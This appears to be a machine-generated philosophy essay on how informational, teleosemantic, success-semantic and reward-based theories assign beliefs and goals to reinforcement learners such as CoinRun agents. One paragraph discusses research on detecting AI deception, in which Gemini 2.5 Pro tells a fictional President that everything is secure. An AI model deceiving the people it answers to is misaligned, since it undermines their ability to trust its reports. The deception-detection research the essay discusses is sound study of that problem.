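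Neander's second condition, which favours more distant causes over nearer ones, does not restore the coin as a candidate for the pattern's content, because the coin is not a more distant cause of the pattern. A cow is a more distant cause of what we see because it reflects the light that reaches the eye. The coin does nothing to make the wall appear on the screen, so a pattern that responds only to the wall would have been the same if the level generator had left the coin out.

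This verdict depends on Neander's insistence on causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Todd Ganson objects that people see how far away things are partly by using cues that are only statistically related to distance. If a state can represent distance through a cue that distance doesn't cause, a network's pattern might represent a coin by means of a wall that the coin doesn't cause. So the pattern represents the wall on Neander's causal version of the informational approach, but it could represent either the wall or the coin on Dretske's version, which relies on correlation.

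### From detecting to wanting

The CoinRun agent also has to respond to enemies to get through a level, and it avoids them. "Enemy there" and "wall there" are the same kind of content, and neither includes an instruction to approach or avoid. A theory of what a network detects is therefore not enough to determine what the network wants.

Dretske gave desire a different basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning. A hungry rat will learn to press a bar that brings food, while a rat that has just eaten its fill may not. On this account, the rat in the cage believes that the light is on and wants food. The account therefore agrees with common sense that an animal can detect one thing and want another.

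Timothy Schroeder developed this into a complete theory, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. His theory best explains how detecting something is connected to wanting it, because an informational theory can explain what the representation is about, and the representation's role in learning can make it part of a desire. On this view, Nora wants tea if her brain registers that she is drinking tea and uses this to reinforce whatever led to it.

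In CoinRun, if the reward of 10 counts as a representation, it represents touching the coin. The training algorithm used that number, but the network never received it, so a desire for the coin would belong to the network and its training apparatus together. When researchers stop the training and test the network alone, the reward no longer drives any learning. Schroeder's theory therefore implies that the agent has no desires during the test, however skilfully it plays.

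Each update depended on the algorithm's estimate of later rewards as well as on the reward itself. If that estimate is learned from the pictures, it may be high near the wall whether or not a coin is there. The reward would then have tracked the coin while the estimate tracked the wall, and Schroeder's definition doesn't specify which of them determines the desire.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire* raises a more general doubt about Schroeder's theory. It questions his move from reward as reinforcement to reward in the ordinary sense of being given something one desires. If these are different, a theory of reinforcement may not explain what desire is. Engineers call the 10 points a reward, but that is no evidence that the agent desired them or the coin.

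A planner offers a way to connect informational content to goals without relying on learning. Its search mechanism tests whether each predicted outcome matches the goal, and such a test is a kind of detector. An informational theory could specify what the detector responds to, and the detector's role in the search would make that the goal. But the test responds to predicted walls rather than actual ones. Neander's theory requires that what a state represents be able to cause it, and a goal is usually about something that hasn't happened yet. The planner's goal could still inherit its content from perception if the search used the same internal patterns for predicted walls as the network uses for walls on the screen. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether it does this.

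## Papineau and success semantics: desires before beliefs

Papineau first settles what a desire is for, then uses desires to work out what beliefs are about. Informational theories work in the opposite order: they start with what a state detects and then need something else to explain what its owner wants.

### Why desires come first

Papineau's essay *Is Representation Rife?* starts from the point that a function is always an effect. A desire for ice cream has its own effect to produce, namely getting its owner to eat ice cream. The belief that grass is green has no such effect, because what a belief makes people do depends on what they want. If Nora believes that her flatmate is in the kitchen, she goes in when she wants company and stays in her room when she wants to be alone. These effects have little in common except that each gets Nora what she wants if the flatmate really is in the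 kitchen. On his account, the belief represents that condition.

In 2016 Papineau put the idea in a general form:

1. A mechanism responds to a representation R with behaviour B.
2. The purpose of the mechanism is to achieve an end E.
3. R represents C, the condition that ensures that B leads to E.

When R is a belief, a desire supplies E. In Millikan's terms, the desire is a consumer of beliefs.

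On this theory, a belief's content depends on what it makes people do, not on what caused it. A forgetful person who goes to the fridge for ice cream believes that there is some in it, even if her belief comes from last week's shopping. A single success doesn't make a belief true. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream without knowing that the stream has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but its belief is still false, because the belief was supposed to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and there was none.

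Some beliefs may be useful because they are false. Natural selection may have inclined people to believe in battle that they won't be hurt, since those who believe it don't run away. Papineau gives the example of Cuthbert Coward, who would rather stay unscratched than win. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he is safe, he will fight, but he won't get what he most wants unless the belief is true. Papineau therefore distinguishes the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to satisfy desires, from special purposes such as keeping cowards fighting, and bases content on the normal purpose alone. One reason to favor the normal purpose is that the special one depends on it. The false belief gets Cuthbert to risk injury only because beliefs normally guide people toward what they want.

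Desires come before beliefs only in the order of explanation. Desires can't perform their function unless beliefs perform theirs, just as the heart can't supply the muscles with oxygen unless the lungs work.

### Success semantics

One can also define truth by successful action without mentioning biology. Frank Ramsey suggested this in 1927, using the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey proposed that the chicken's behaviour amounts to a belief that they are. Nanay (2012) points out in *Success semantics* that Ramsey meant this to cover only simple beliefs, not those that people express in words. Jamie Whyte extended it to all beliefs in 1990. In his version, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire the belief combines with, the resulting action will fulfil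 that desire.

Most actions depend on several beliefs at once. Nora's belief that there is tea in the tin does not guarantee success if she is wrong about the kettle. The usual reply treats the definition as a set of simultaneous equations. The belief about the tin combines with a belief about the kettle when Nora makes tea, with a belief about her aunt's tastes when she needs a present, and with a belief about prices when she writes a shopping list. The content of the belief about the tin is what it contributes to success in all these combinations.

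Unforeseen obstacles are a harder problem for success semantics. Nanay describes someone who correctly believes that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. All her beliefs are true, but she still fails. Whyte answers that everyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, and that this belief was false. Nanay replies that people often act without being sure of success, and that not believing in an obstacle is different from believing there is none. If we define the extra belief as whatever would make success certain, the theory becomes empty.

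Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel suggested instead that the belief is implicit, because someone who succeeds in opening the cupboard is in a position to know that it wasn't locked. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) objects that this accounts for the belief only when the action succeeds, but the theory needs a false belief to explain why an action failed.

In later versions, correct representations make success more likely but don't guarantee it. Nanay limits this claim to the states that guide an action most directly, such as those that guide a hand towards a cup. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, makes a similar claim about true beliefs. González de Prado Salas argues that unforeseen obstacles undermine Nanay's version too.

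Papineau's definition includes a guarantee, so he must also account for the locked cupboard. He could perhaps use Millikan's mapping rule, since whether the cupboard is locked does not vary with the belief about where the cookies are.

### One equation with two unknowns

Success semantics uses the satisfaction of desires to explain the truth of beliefs, but satisfaction needs explaining just as much. An obvious remedy is to add a matching principle for desires, on which a desire's satisfaction condition is whatever the resulting actions are guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs behind them are true. Papineau objects that this principle and the one for beliefs amount to the same claim, that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them. He compares using that claim to explain both truth and satisfaction to solving one equation with two unknowns. From x + y = 10, we can work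 out that x is 3 if y is 7, but we can't work out the value of either from the equation alone.

His permutation argument makes the objection more precise. If one assignment of contents to beliefs and desires fits the claim, so does any other that swaps the things they are about, provided it makes the same swap in both. Suppose Nora has two tins, one of tea and one of coffee. She has two possible desire states, D1 and D2, and two possible belief states, B1 and B2. We know only which tin she opens when each pair of one desire and one belief is active.

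| Active states | Tin she opens | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 and B1 | Left | Wants tea, believes the tea is on the left | Wants coffee, believes the coffee is on the left |
| D1 and B2 | Right | Wants tea, believes the tea is on the right | Wants coffee, believes the coffee is on the right |
| D2 and B1 | Right | Wants coffee, believes the tea is on the left | Wants tea, believes the coffee is on the left |
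| D2 and B2 | Left | Wants coffee, believes the tea is on the right | Wants tea, believes the coffee is on the right |

On both readings, Nora gets what she wants in every row if her belief is true.

The claim only concerns what happens when beliefs are true, so it allows any amount of error. It therefore permits the swapped reading, even though that reading may seem absurd. If B1 normally occurs when the tea is on the left, the swapped reading implies that Nora is nearly always wrong about her tins and nearly always gets the drink she didn't want. We could exclude this swap by adding a rule that most beliefs are true.

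The extra rule does not help when two outcomes always occur together. If we say that Nora wants the electricity meter to turn and believes boiling the kettle will make it turn, her belief is true and she gets what she wants every time. The CoinRun planner, the imagined version of the agent with a separate goal state, has the same problem in training. It may have wanted the coin and predicted that its route led to the coin, or wanted the right-hand end and predicted that its route led there, and either prediction would have been true in every training level.

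Researchers face a similar problem when they study lying by language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a test in which the prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding a facility where an incident has occurred. The President asks whether everything is secure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that it is. The model may have represented the scene as real and aimed to mislead the President, or represented it as fiction and aimed to play its part. The answer alone is consistent with both. But the model also described the agent's posture and racing pulse, as a short story would, which is some independent evidence that it was treating the scene as fiction. Given this evidence about the model's belief, the researchers could say more about its aim.

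### What extinguishes a desire

Papineau's and Whyte's theories both need an independent account of satisfaction. One candidate is Bertrand Russell's proposal in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) that an animal desires whatever would end its present activity. A hungry animal is restless, sniffs about, goes where food is often found, eats, and then may lie down and sleep. Russell calls this a behaviour-cycle, and its purpose is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet. The animal need not have food in mind, because discomfort keeps it active until the discomfort stops. This also explains how people can be mistaken about their own desires, since they can learn only from experience what will stop a discomfort.

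Papineau mentions two kinds of counterexample. Eating a salted peanut satisfies the desire for one but makes people want peanuts more. A desire can also disappear without being satisfied, as when Aesop's fox can't reach the grapes and decides they were sour anyway.

According to Shojaeenejad, Whyte would reply to the peanut example that the desire for the first peanut has gone and a new desire for another one has replaced it. That is plausible if we already know that the desire was for one peanut. But if a single brain state stays active from the first peanut to the last, the extinction theory gives us no independent reason to count it as a series of desires.

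The grapes are a more serious problem for Russell, but his own discussion suggests a way to deal with them. An animal that falls off a cliff struggles until it hits the ground and then lies still, but nobody thinks it wanted to hit the ground. Part of Russell's explanation is that an animal that survives a fall tends not to repeat it.

### What reinforces behaviour

In 1991 Whyte combined extinction with reinforcement. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, reconstructs the proposal roughly as follows: a desire D is for an outcome G if D causes some action A, A brings about G, G makes D go away, and this makes D more likely to cause A in future. Sour milk can remove the desire for food, but it won't make anyone more likely to drink it the next time they are hungry. The fox's desire for grapes also goes away without making the fox more likely to jump for them again. The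 peanuts remain a problem, because Whyte still requires the desire to go away. A theory that relied on reinforcement alone would handle them better, since eating one peanut makes people more likely to reach for the bowl.

Reinforcement creates a different problem when people can't tell whether they got what they wanted. Shojaeenejad describes an investor who sends money to a fraudulent company and watches her balance rise on a screen. The rising number quiets her desire for more money and encourages her to send more, so Whyte's proposal implies that she wanted the number to rise.

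Whyte tried to exclude such cases by counting only outcomes that would still satisfy and reinforce however much the person's perception improved. The investor would presumably stop paying if she could see the company's real accounts. But better eyesight would not help her, and Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we have to know what people want before we can say which improvements are relevant. To solve this, Shojaeenejad starts with desires for one's own experiences, such as the taste of cherries, which an imitation cherry satisfies as well as a real one. He then builds up to desires about the outside world in stages.

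Papineau objects to the reinforcement theory on the grounds that people can get what they want without any reinforcement of the means. He has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but he has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. He regards reinforcement as a fairly primitive way to benefit from experience. An animal that cannot reason about means can benefit only by acquiring a new desire for whatever has led to food, whereas people can remember that the shop sells chocolate and go there when they want some.

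This example is weaker than it looks, because Whyte's proposal requires only that a desire for chocolate be more likely to send Papineau to the shop again. Papineau could meet that requirement without wanting to visit the shop for its own sake. A better example would be a customer who buys the last bar of chocolate on the day the shop closes for good. He gets what he wanted, but because he knows the shop has closed, he is no more likely to go there again.

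### Chandler's objection

Whyte never claimed that extinction and reinforcement could account for every desire. Chandler mentions the desire to be cremated, which no one is around to lose, or to learn from, once it has been fulfilled. Whyte's plan had three stages:

1. Use extinction and reinforcement to find the contents of some basic desires.
2. Use those desires to find the truth conditions of the beliefs that combine with them.
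3. Use those beliefs to find the contents of the remaining desires.

Chandler argues that the plan can't get beyond the second stage. Whyte defined a belief's truth condition by its success with any desire it might combine with. If a belief combines only with basic desires, it doesn't lead to any others. If it also combines with other desires, we need to know their contents to find the belief's truth condition, but those contents are what we were trying to find.

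Solving for all the beliefs and desires at once does not seem to avoid this problem, as the tins example illustrates. Suppose extinction and reinforcement establish that D1 is a desire for tea. Then B1 must at least be the belief that the tea is on the left, and B2 the belief that it is on the right. But D2 could still be a desire for coffee, if B1 is also the belief that the coffee is on the right, or a desire for cocoa, if B1 is also the belief that the cocoa is there. Knowing what D1 is a desire for settles only the part of each belief's content that is relevant to D1.

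Chandler adds in a footnote that even true beliefs lead to many results that nobody cares about. It would therefore be hard at the third stage to distinguish Nora's tea from the steam on her windows.

### What the desire was selected to produce

Papineau doesn't need Whyte's three stages, because on his theory every desire has a satisfaction condition from the start, set by its biological purpose. The purpose of the desire for peanuts is to get its owner to eat them, so eating them satisfies the desire whether or not she then wants more. The fox's desire was to eat the grapes, so it went unsatisfied even though it disappeared.

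The desire to be cremated is harder to explain, since no one can have acquired it because of its past success. Papineau allows desires to have derived functions in Millikan's sense, so he could say that this one gets its purpose from the mechanisms that formed it. His theory would then depend on the success of Millikan's explanation of new desires. He also has to say which of a desire's many useful effects is its purpose. He chooses its peculiar function, the effect whose absence shows that the desire itself has failed and not some other part of the system.

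Papineau has a further argument against theories that do without biological purposes. True beliefs lead to success only if people reason validly from them. Philosophers usually define valid reasoning as reasoning that preserves truth, so a definition of truth that relies on validity is circular. Papineau avoids the circle by describing the purposes of desires, beliefs and inference together. Desires are supposed to produce certain results, beliefs are supposed to occur in circumstances that suit the actions they prompt, and inference is supposed to produce new beliefs that suit the circumstances if the old ones did. None of these descriptions mentions truth or validity, so he can then define both in terms of achieving the relevant purposes. A success semanticist without biology would need another way to distinguish good inferences from bad ones.

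### One planner with three goals

A model-based reinforcement learner, such as the CoinRun planner, separates its predictions from its goal, which makes it a natural candidate for Papineau's theory. Engineers call the predictive part a world model, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) contrasts learning one with learning a policy directly from demonstrations. In *Is Representation Rife?* Papineau says that even a simple set of innate dispositions would meet his requirements, if drives and sensory states triggered them in combination.

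Suppose a planner is trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun. The coin is beside the wall and earns points as before, but play continues after the agent touches it. A goal state switches on at the start of each level, which starts the planner's search, and switches off once the wall is directly ahead.

After training, someone changes the game so that the coin, the wall and a new gem are in three different places and only the gem earns points. The training algorithm is still running but has not yet changed any weights. The planner runs past the coin and the gem to the wall.

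Each theory of satisfaction gives the planner a different goal. According to success semantics, the world model's prediction about the chosen route is true under whatever condition guarantees that the route achieves the goal, so the goal determines what the model predicts.

| Theory | What determines the goal | Goal | Prediction about the route | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | What switches the goal state off | Reaching the wall | It leads to the wall | Yes |
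| Reinforcement | What would now strengthen the behaviour | Touching the gem | It leads to the gem | No |
| Selection | What explains why training kept the goal state | Touching the coin | It leads to the coin | No |

On Whyte's combined theory, the planner has no basic desire, because nothing both switches off its goal state and reinforces its behaviour. The wall only switches off the goal state, and the gem only reinforces behaviour.

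The reinforcement theory has the least plausible result. It implies that changing which object earns points gave the planner a new goal, even though no gem appeared in training and the change did not alter the planner. Dretske's version avoids this because it identifies the goal by what actually reinforced the behaviour in the past, which was the coin. But it then gives the same answer as the selection theory, because any selection that shaped a network's goal state consisted of reward training. Papineau can distinguish the two in animals by treating reinforcement as a method of learning that natural selection produced for further purposes, but a network has no such evolutionary history.

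Even if reward training does count as selection, we cannot be sure that the planner's goal is the coin, because the planner got to the coin by reaching the right-hand end.

The table also implies that the same prediction in the world model is about the wall, the gem or the coin depending on the goal. This is odd because engineers often train a world model separately, by comparing its predictions with what happens next. If this planner's model learned to predict the next picture on the screen, its predictions can succeed or fail whatever the planner desires. Papineau started with desires because beliefs have no results of their own, and that reason would no longer apply. It would still apply if the model had been trained only through the rewards it helped to earn.

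Once we have settled the world model's content independently, we can infer the goal from behaviour, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. If the model correctly predicted pictures of the coin along one route and of the wall along another, and the planner chose the route to the wall, that is good evidence that the planner was searching for the wall. The training levels could not provide this evidence, because every picture of the end of a level contained both.

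The inference can also run in Papineau's direction, from goals to the world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this is possible for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals on request. Their method offers the agent a choice between two outcomes it cannot both achieve, and its choice reveals which one it is more likely to bring about. From enough such choices they can recover P, the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation. Their estimate is wrong by at most

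√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For an agent that never falls short on goals of up to 51 steps, a probability of 0.5 can be off by at most 0.1. Richens and colleagues also proved that the method reveals nothing about an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action.

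The theorem assumes that we know which goal the agent was given and that the agent is good at achieving it. Assuming competence rules out readings like the swapped one, on which Nora keeps getting the wrong drink. But the CoinRun planner was never given a choice of goals, and in training it was equally good at reaching the coin and reaching the wall.

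## Whether reward training gives a system goals

Most of these verdicts on the CoinRun agent assume that reward training can give purposes to states inside a network. Even if it can, having a purpose is not the same as having a goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood but has no desires, and every part of a network could similarly have a function without the network as a whole pursuing anything.

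Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what kind of history gives a whole system a goal. He treats functions and goals as two sources of standards. A glacier has neither, so it can't move down its valley well or badly. A heart can pump well or badly because it has a function, but it isn't an agent. An agent's actions succeed or fail according to whether they help it reach its goals.

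### A classifier that pursues nothing

Butlin starts from Dretske's conditions for action, which the rat in the cage meets. The rat learned to press the bar when its brain was in a certain state, and it learned this partly because that state correlated with the light. Because the conditions require learning, they exclude thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

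AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets Dretske's conditions. It was trained by supervised learning. In each step, it received a picture and assigned a probability to every category, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to make the correct label more probable. After enough pictures, some pattern of activity in the network occurred when it received pictures of pandas and caused it to answer "panda". Training preserved the link between the pattern and the answer because the pattern occurred with pictures of pandas. But AlexNet only classifies pictures, so Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak.

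He points out that AlexNet's training feedback specified the right answer for each picture, and that the network's answers didn't affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a reward measures how well things went without specifying the best move, and each move affects the situation the program faces next. A move can therefore have instrumental value, meaning that it is worth making for what it leads to.

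On Butlin's "instrumental view", a system is an agent if and only if a learning process sensitive to instrumental value helped to shape how it responds to different inputs. Such a process uses information about how the system's outputs change its later inputs, and its function is to promote a specific form of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction. Learning from reward is not enough by itself. A program can learn from reward which of several slot machines pays best, but pulling one lever doesn't change the situation it faces next, so Butlin does not generally count such programs as agents.

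### How credit passes back to an earlier move

Butlin's main example of an agent is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward the move just earned, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms together are a new estimate of the move's value, made one step later, and the error is the difference between this and the old estimate.

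Suppose a game-playing program is at the foot of a ladder. It can grab a ring worth 2 points, which ends the game, or climb, which earns nothing. The chest at the top is worth 10 points, and opening it also ends the game. The program has already learned that the ring is worth 2, and its other estimates are still 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. The table shows its first three climbs.

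| Climb | Error for climbing | New estimate for climbing | Error for opening the chest | New estimate for opening the chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

The first climb leaves the estimate for climbing at 0, because the estimate for the chest is still 0 when the program gets to the top. Opening the chest then raises the estimate for the chest to 5. On the second climb, the error for climbing is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the estimate for climbing to 2.25. This is more than the 2 points for the ring, so the program now ranks climbing above the ring, although climbing has never earned a point. With further practice, the estimates for climbing and for the chest approach 9 and 10.

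Butlin counts two other methods, R-Max and Monte Carlo control, as sensitive to instrumental value. R-Max learns tables of where each action leads and how much reward each situation brings, then uses them to plan several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that has followed each action, and Butlin counts it even though it never represents where an action leads.

By this standard the CoinRun agent has a goal, since its training algorithm gave early moves credit for later rewards. It would have one even if training had produced only a tendency to move right, which on Millikan's theory represents no destination. Butlin says explicitly that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something more demanding,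 which may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

Some writers on AI think a history of reinforcement learning tells us much less about whether a system is an agent. A policy's behaviour often affects the data it later learns from, but *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* does not count this as strong evidence of agency. The disagreement is partly about what an agent is. For Butlin, the right training is part of what makes a system an agent. If agency instead depends on how a system works now, for example whether it plans, then its training is only evidence about whether it is an agent.

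### Frozen networks, copies and text predictors

Engineers often stop training a program once it performs well enough and then run it with fixed weights. Butlin judges whether such a network is an agent by what caused its outputs. A frozen CoinRun network still runs to the right because of what happened in training, so it is still an agent. An untrained network becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. Butlin prefers this test to defining an agent as anything that can learn to act for instrumental value, which would exclude the frozen network and include an untrained one that moved at random. Schroeder's theory, by contrast, implies that the CoinRun agent's desires end when its learning does.

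Butlin's reliance on history also leads to his least intuitive verdict, that two networks can behave identically even though only one is an agent. Engineers can record which move a trained agent makes in each situation, then use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. Both networks might run past the coin in exactly the same way, but on Butlin's view the second is not an agent, because its learning was not sensitive to later rewards. Those rewards explain why the recorded moves are in the training data, but the second network would have learned useless moves just as readily.

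The comparison with biology suggests a reply. Cells also copy DNA whether or not the genes are useful, yet a newborn animal's heart has the function of pumping because of what earlier hearts did. Similarly, if engineers copy an agent because it scores well, its dispositions survive in the copy because of their effects. Butlin could accept that these dispositions have functions and still deny that the copy has a goal, but he would then have to explain why copying can pass on functions but not goals.

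A language model trained only to predict text is in much the same position as AlexNet. The training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, then moves on to more text, which the prediction does not affect. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Choosing a word for its later effects could then be useful, but the model has not been trained to do so. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly argues that pure predictors have no apparent incentive to develop instrumental abilities that extend beyond a single prediction.

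In 2022 Butlin concluded that such models are not agents. He now regards basic chatbots as borderline, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on a paper he published in 2024. His reason is that they can also learn from the text in a prompt, and this learning may be systematic enough to count. Current language models have usually had more training than basic chatbots, since developers also reward them for outputs such as correct proofs and working code (*How to Count AIs*, 2026).

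### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

Butlin's argument depends on an analogy between learning and natural selection. The analogy is imperfect because natural selection needs a population in which some members leave more offspring than others, while training can involve only one network. Gradient descent adjusts that network's weights by calculating which way to change each one to improve the result, and it requires no competing networks. If functions require selection and selection requires competitors, the states of a trained network may have no selected functions.

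A selected-effects explanation needs real predecessors whose effects made a difference to what survived. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training as a form of search over the space of policies. Most of the policies in that space belong to networks that training might have produced but didn't, so they never had any effects and can't serve as the rivals in such an explanation.

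Justin Garson's generalized selected-effects theory comes closer to an answer because it allows a function to come from differential retention as well as differential reproduction. Garson's main example is the synapse, a connection between nerve cells. Synapses have no offspring, but the brain keeps some and loses others depending on what they do, so the ones it keeps can acquire functions. Garson still requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Otherwise, the hardness of rocks on a beach would have the function of resisting the waves, because hard rocks outlast soft ones.

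The moves available to a reinforcement learner seem to meet Garson's requirement. The probabilities that a policy assigns to them add up to 1, so one move can become more probable only if others become less probable. The learner also tries different moves, and the ones that lead to more reward tend to last. A disposition to climb the ladder could therefore acquire the function of getting the chest. The probabilities AlexNet assigns to labels also add up to 1, but AlexNet doesn't learn by trying out labels, because the training data supply the right one.

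Competitors are harder to find among the weights and internal states. Gradient descent adjusts weights, for example from 0.31 to 0.29, rather than keeping some and discarding others. A planner's goal state may also have had no rivals inside the network. Garson's theory could apply if several possible goal states influenced behaviour early in training and one gradually came to control it, but someone would have to show that this happened. The theory therefore supports functions for dispositions to act more firmly than functions for a stored goal, but the stored goal most needs a function if Millikan and Papineau are to explain what a planner wants.

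Butlin relies instead on Nicholas Shea, a philosopher who treats natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate sources of functions. In both, a feature lasts because of its effects. But lasting because of an effect can't be enough to make that effect a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about outcomes robustly, often by using representations. Butlin adds that methods of learning have functions themselves, which they get from natural selection or from designers.

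This avoids the objection by dropping the claim that functions require rivals. A critic may find the list of two sources arbitrary, but Shea can answer that cognitive science already explains behaviour successfully by citing features that either process has preserved. Butlin's addition is riskier, because if a training algorithm matters because its designers had a purpose for it, someone could argue that the network inherits that purpose. The CoinRun agent's goal would then be the coin only because the designers wanted it to be.

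### Desire as reward

Schroeder's theory that desires are what drive reward-based learning does not depend on whether learning is a kind of selection. In 2014 he and Nomy Arpaly presented it as a theory of intrinsic desires (wanting something for its own sake). Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recounts their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, which makes him more likely to step that way again, Juan wanted the smile, or perhaps the approval it expressed.

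The theory is appealing partly because it distinguishes desire from a tendency to act. Warren Quinn imagined Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across without enjoying it or seeing any point in it. Radioman has the tendency but seems to lack the desire. The theory also distinguishes desire from pleasure. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* cites a study in which hospitalized heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a small dose of morphine, although they rated such doses as worthless. They would not do the same for salt water.

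Pober objects that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. The system continually computes both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects, and the learning signal is the difference between them. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that a desire is a state of the part that registers received reward, but Pober argues that it must be a state of the part that predicts reward, because prediction is what motivates people to go and get things. One of his examples is Marge, who feels disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, she apparently wanted frog legs all along, since her brain was already organized to treat the taste as a reward. On Pober's theory, she began to want them once she had learned to expect something good.

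Pober's revision also changes what the theory implies about addiction. Addicts' brains consistently predict more reward from the drug than it delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a mistaken prediction rather than a desire, and argue that addicts may therefore be less responsible for what they do. If predictions of reward are desires, that argument fails. The morphine study also seems to fit Pober's version better, because the addicts worked for doses they did not value once they had them.

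The two versions can give different results for CoinRun, where the received reward tracked the coin but the algorithm's estimate of future reward may have tracked the wall. The algorithm has an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how well things are going, and Tan argues that programs with this design could have desires. If so, the original theory suggests that the system desires the coin, and Pober's may suggest that it desires to be near the wall.

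Pober's version could also allow desires in some frozen programs, such as a DQN, which still predicts reward and chooses its moves by those predictions. The frozen CoinRun policy is different because it chooses moves without using the critic.

Butlin thinks that desire requires more than any of this. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he uses Radioman to argue that even a system that represents its goals and acts on them may have no desires. To have desires, it would also have to use its goals in practical reasoning, and acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make them fit together, for example through a common reward signal or through frustration when two goals conflict. Reward training is therefore also relevant to desire because it can make many goals fit together in one system, though CoinRun, with its single reward, involved few goals to integrate.

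### Target states and success metrics

Some of these disagreements arise because "goal" can mean either a target state or a success metric. A target state is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim at, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is a quantity that measures how good a state is, such as the strength of the reward signal in the brain when someone eats the ice cream. People and programs usually acquire target states by learning which states score highly on a success metric.

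In CoinRun, reward was a success metric during training. There is little reason to think it was also a target state, since the network never received the reward value. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin notes that when a network learns without a model of its environment, the reward arrives after the network has processed the input, so it can change how the network handles later inputs but not that one. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) also warns that a trained agent may not internalize the reward function as its goal.

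For a program that is still learning, reward seems to be a goal in some sense, and not only a cause of changes to the weights. The program at the foot of the ladder has to choose between taking the ring, whose value it has already learned, and trying the ladder, which might turn out better. To choose well, it needs a common measure for the points it can expect and the points it might discover, and reward provides one. A frozen network no longer has to make this trade-off, so the argument doesn't show that reward is still a goal for it.

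The design of the program matters too. R-Max keeps a table of the reward in each situation, adds up the predicted rewards for each possible sequence of moves and begins the sequence with the highest total. It therefore uses predicted reward directly to choose its moves, even if nobody updates the table again. In algorithm distillation, another method Butlin mentions, a network can link past rewards to the observations and actions that preceded them, and these links affect what it does next. Whether such systems come to want reward itself is a more serious question than it is for the CoinRun agent.

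The distinction also allows a single run to be a success on one account and a failure on another. If training produced a planner that searches for the right-hand end of the level, a run that passes the coin and reaches the end earns no points. The run is a success on Kingsbury's reading of Millikan, because it reached the state the planner was searching for, but a failure on Butlin's account, because it didn't earn the reward that training promoted.

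## Accounts of goals that do not depend on the past

Millikan, Papineau and Butlin all use a system's past to work out what it is for. Their critics can point to two networks that differ only in their pasts.

### Two networks with identical weights

Suppose engineers train two CoinRun agents. The first earns 10 points for touching the coin, as in the original game. The second earns 10 points for reaching the spot at the right-hand end of the level where the coin always is during training. Both networks start with the same weights, play the same levels and pick their actions with the same random numbers. Both agents therefore earn their points at the same moment in every level, so the training algorithm makes the same adjustments to both and they end up with identical weights.

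From then on, the two agents will behave alike in every possible level. If the coin is in the middle, both will run past it to the wall. Yet on Papineau's theory, the first agent may have wanted the coin and failed, while the second wanted to reach the right-hand end and succeeded. On Millikan's theory, they also differ if they are purely reactive, because the same pattern means "coin there" in one network and "right-hand end there" in the other. Neander's theory also relies on history, but on that theory the pattern means "wall there" in both networks if it responds to the wall in both.

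People usually attribute goals to explain and predict behaviour. If someone mixed up the two files, no test of the agents could reveal which was which, because they would behave identically. A critic can reasonably question the claim that only one of them wants the coin.

### Swampman

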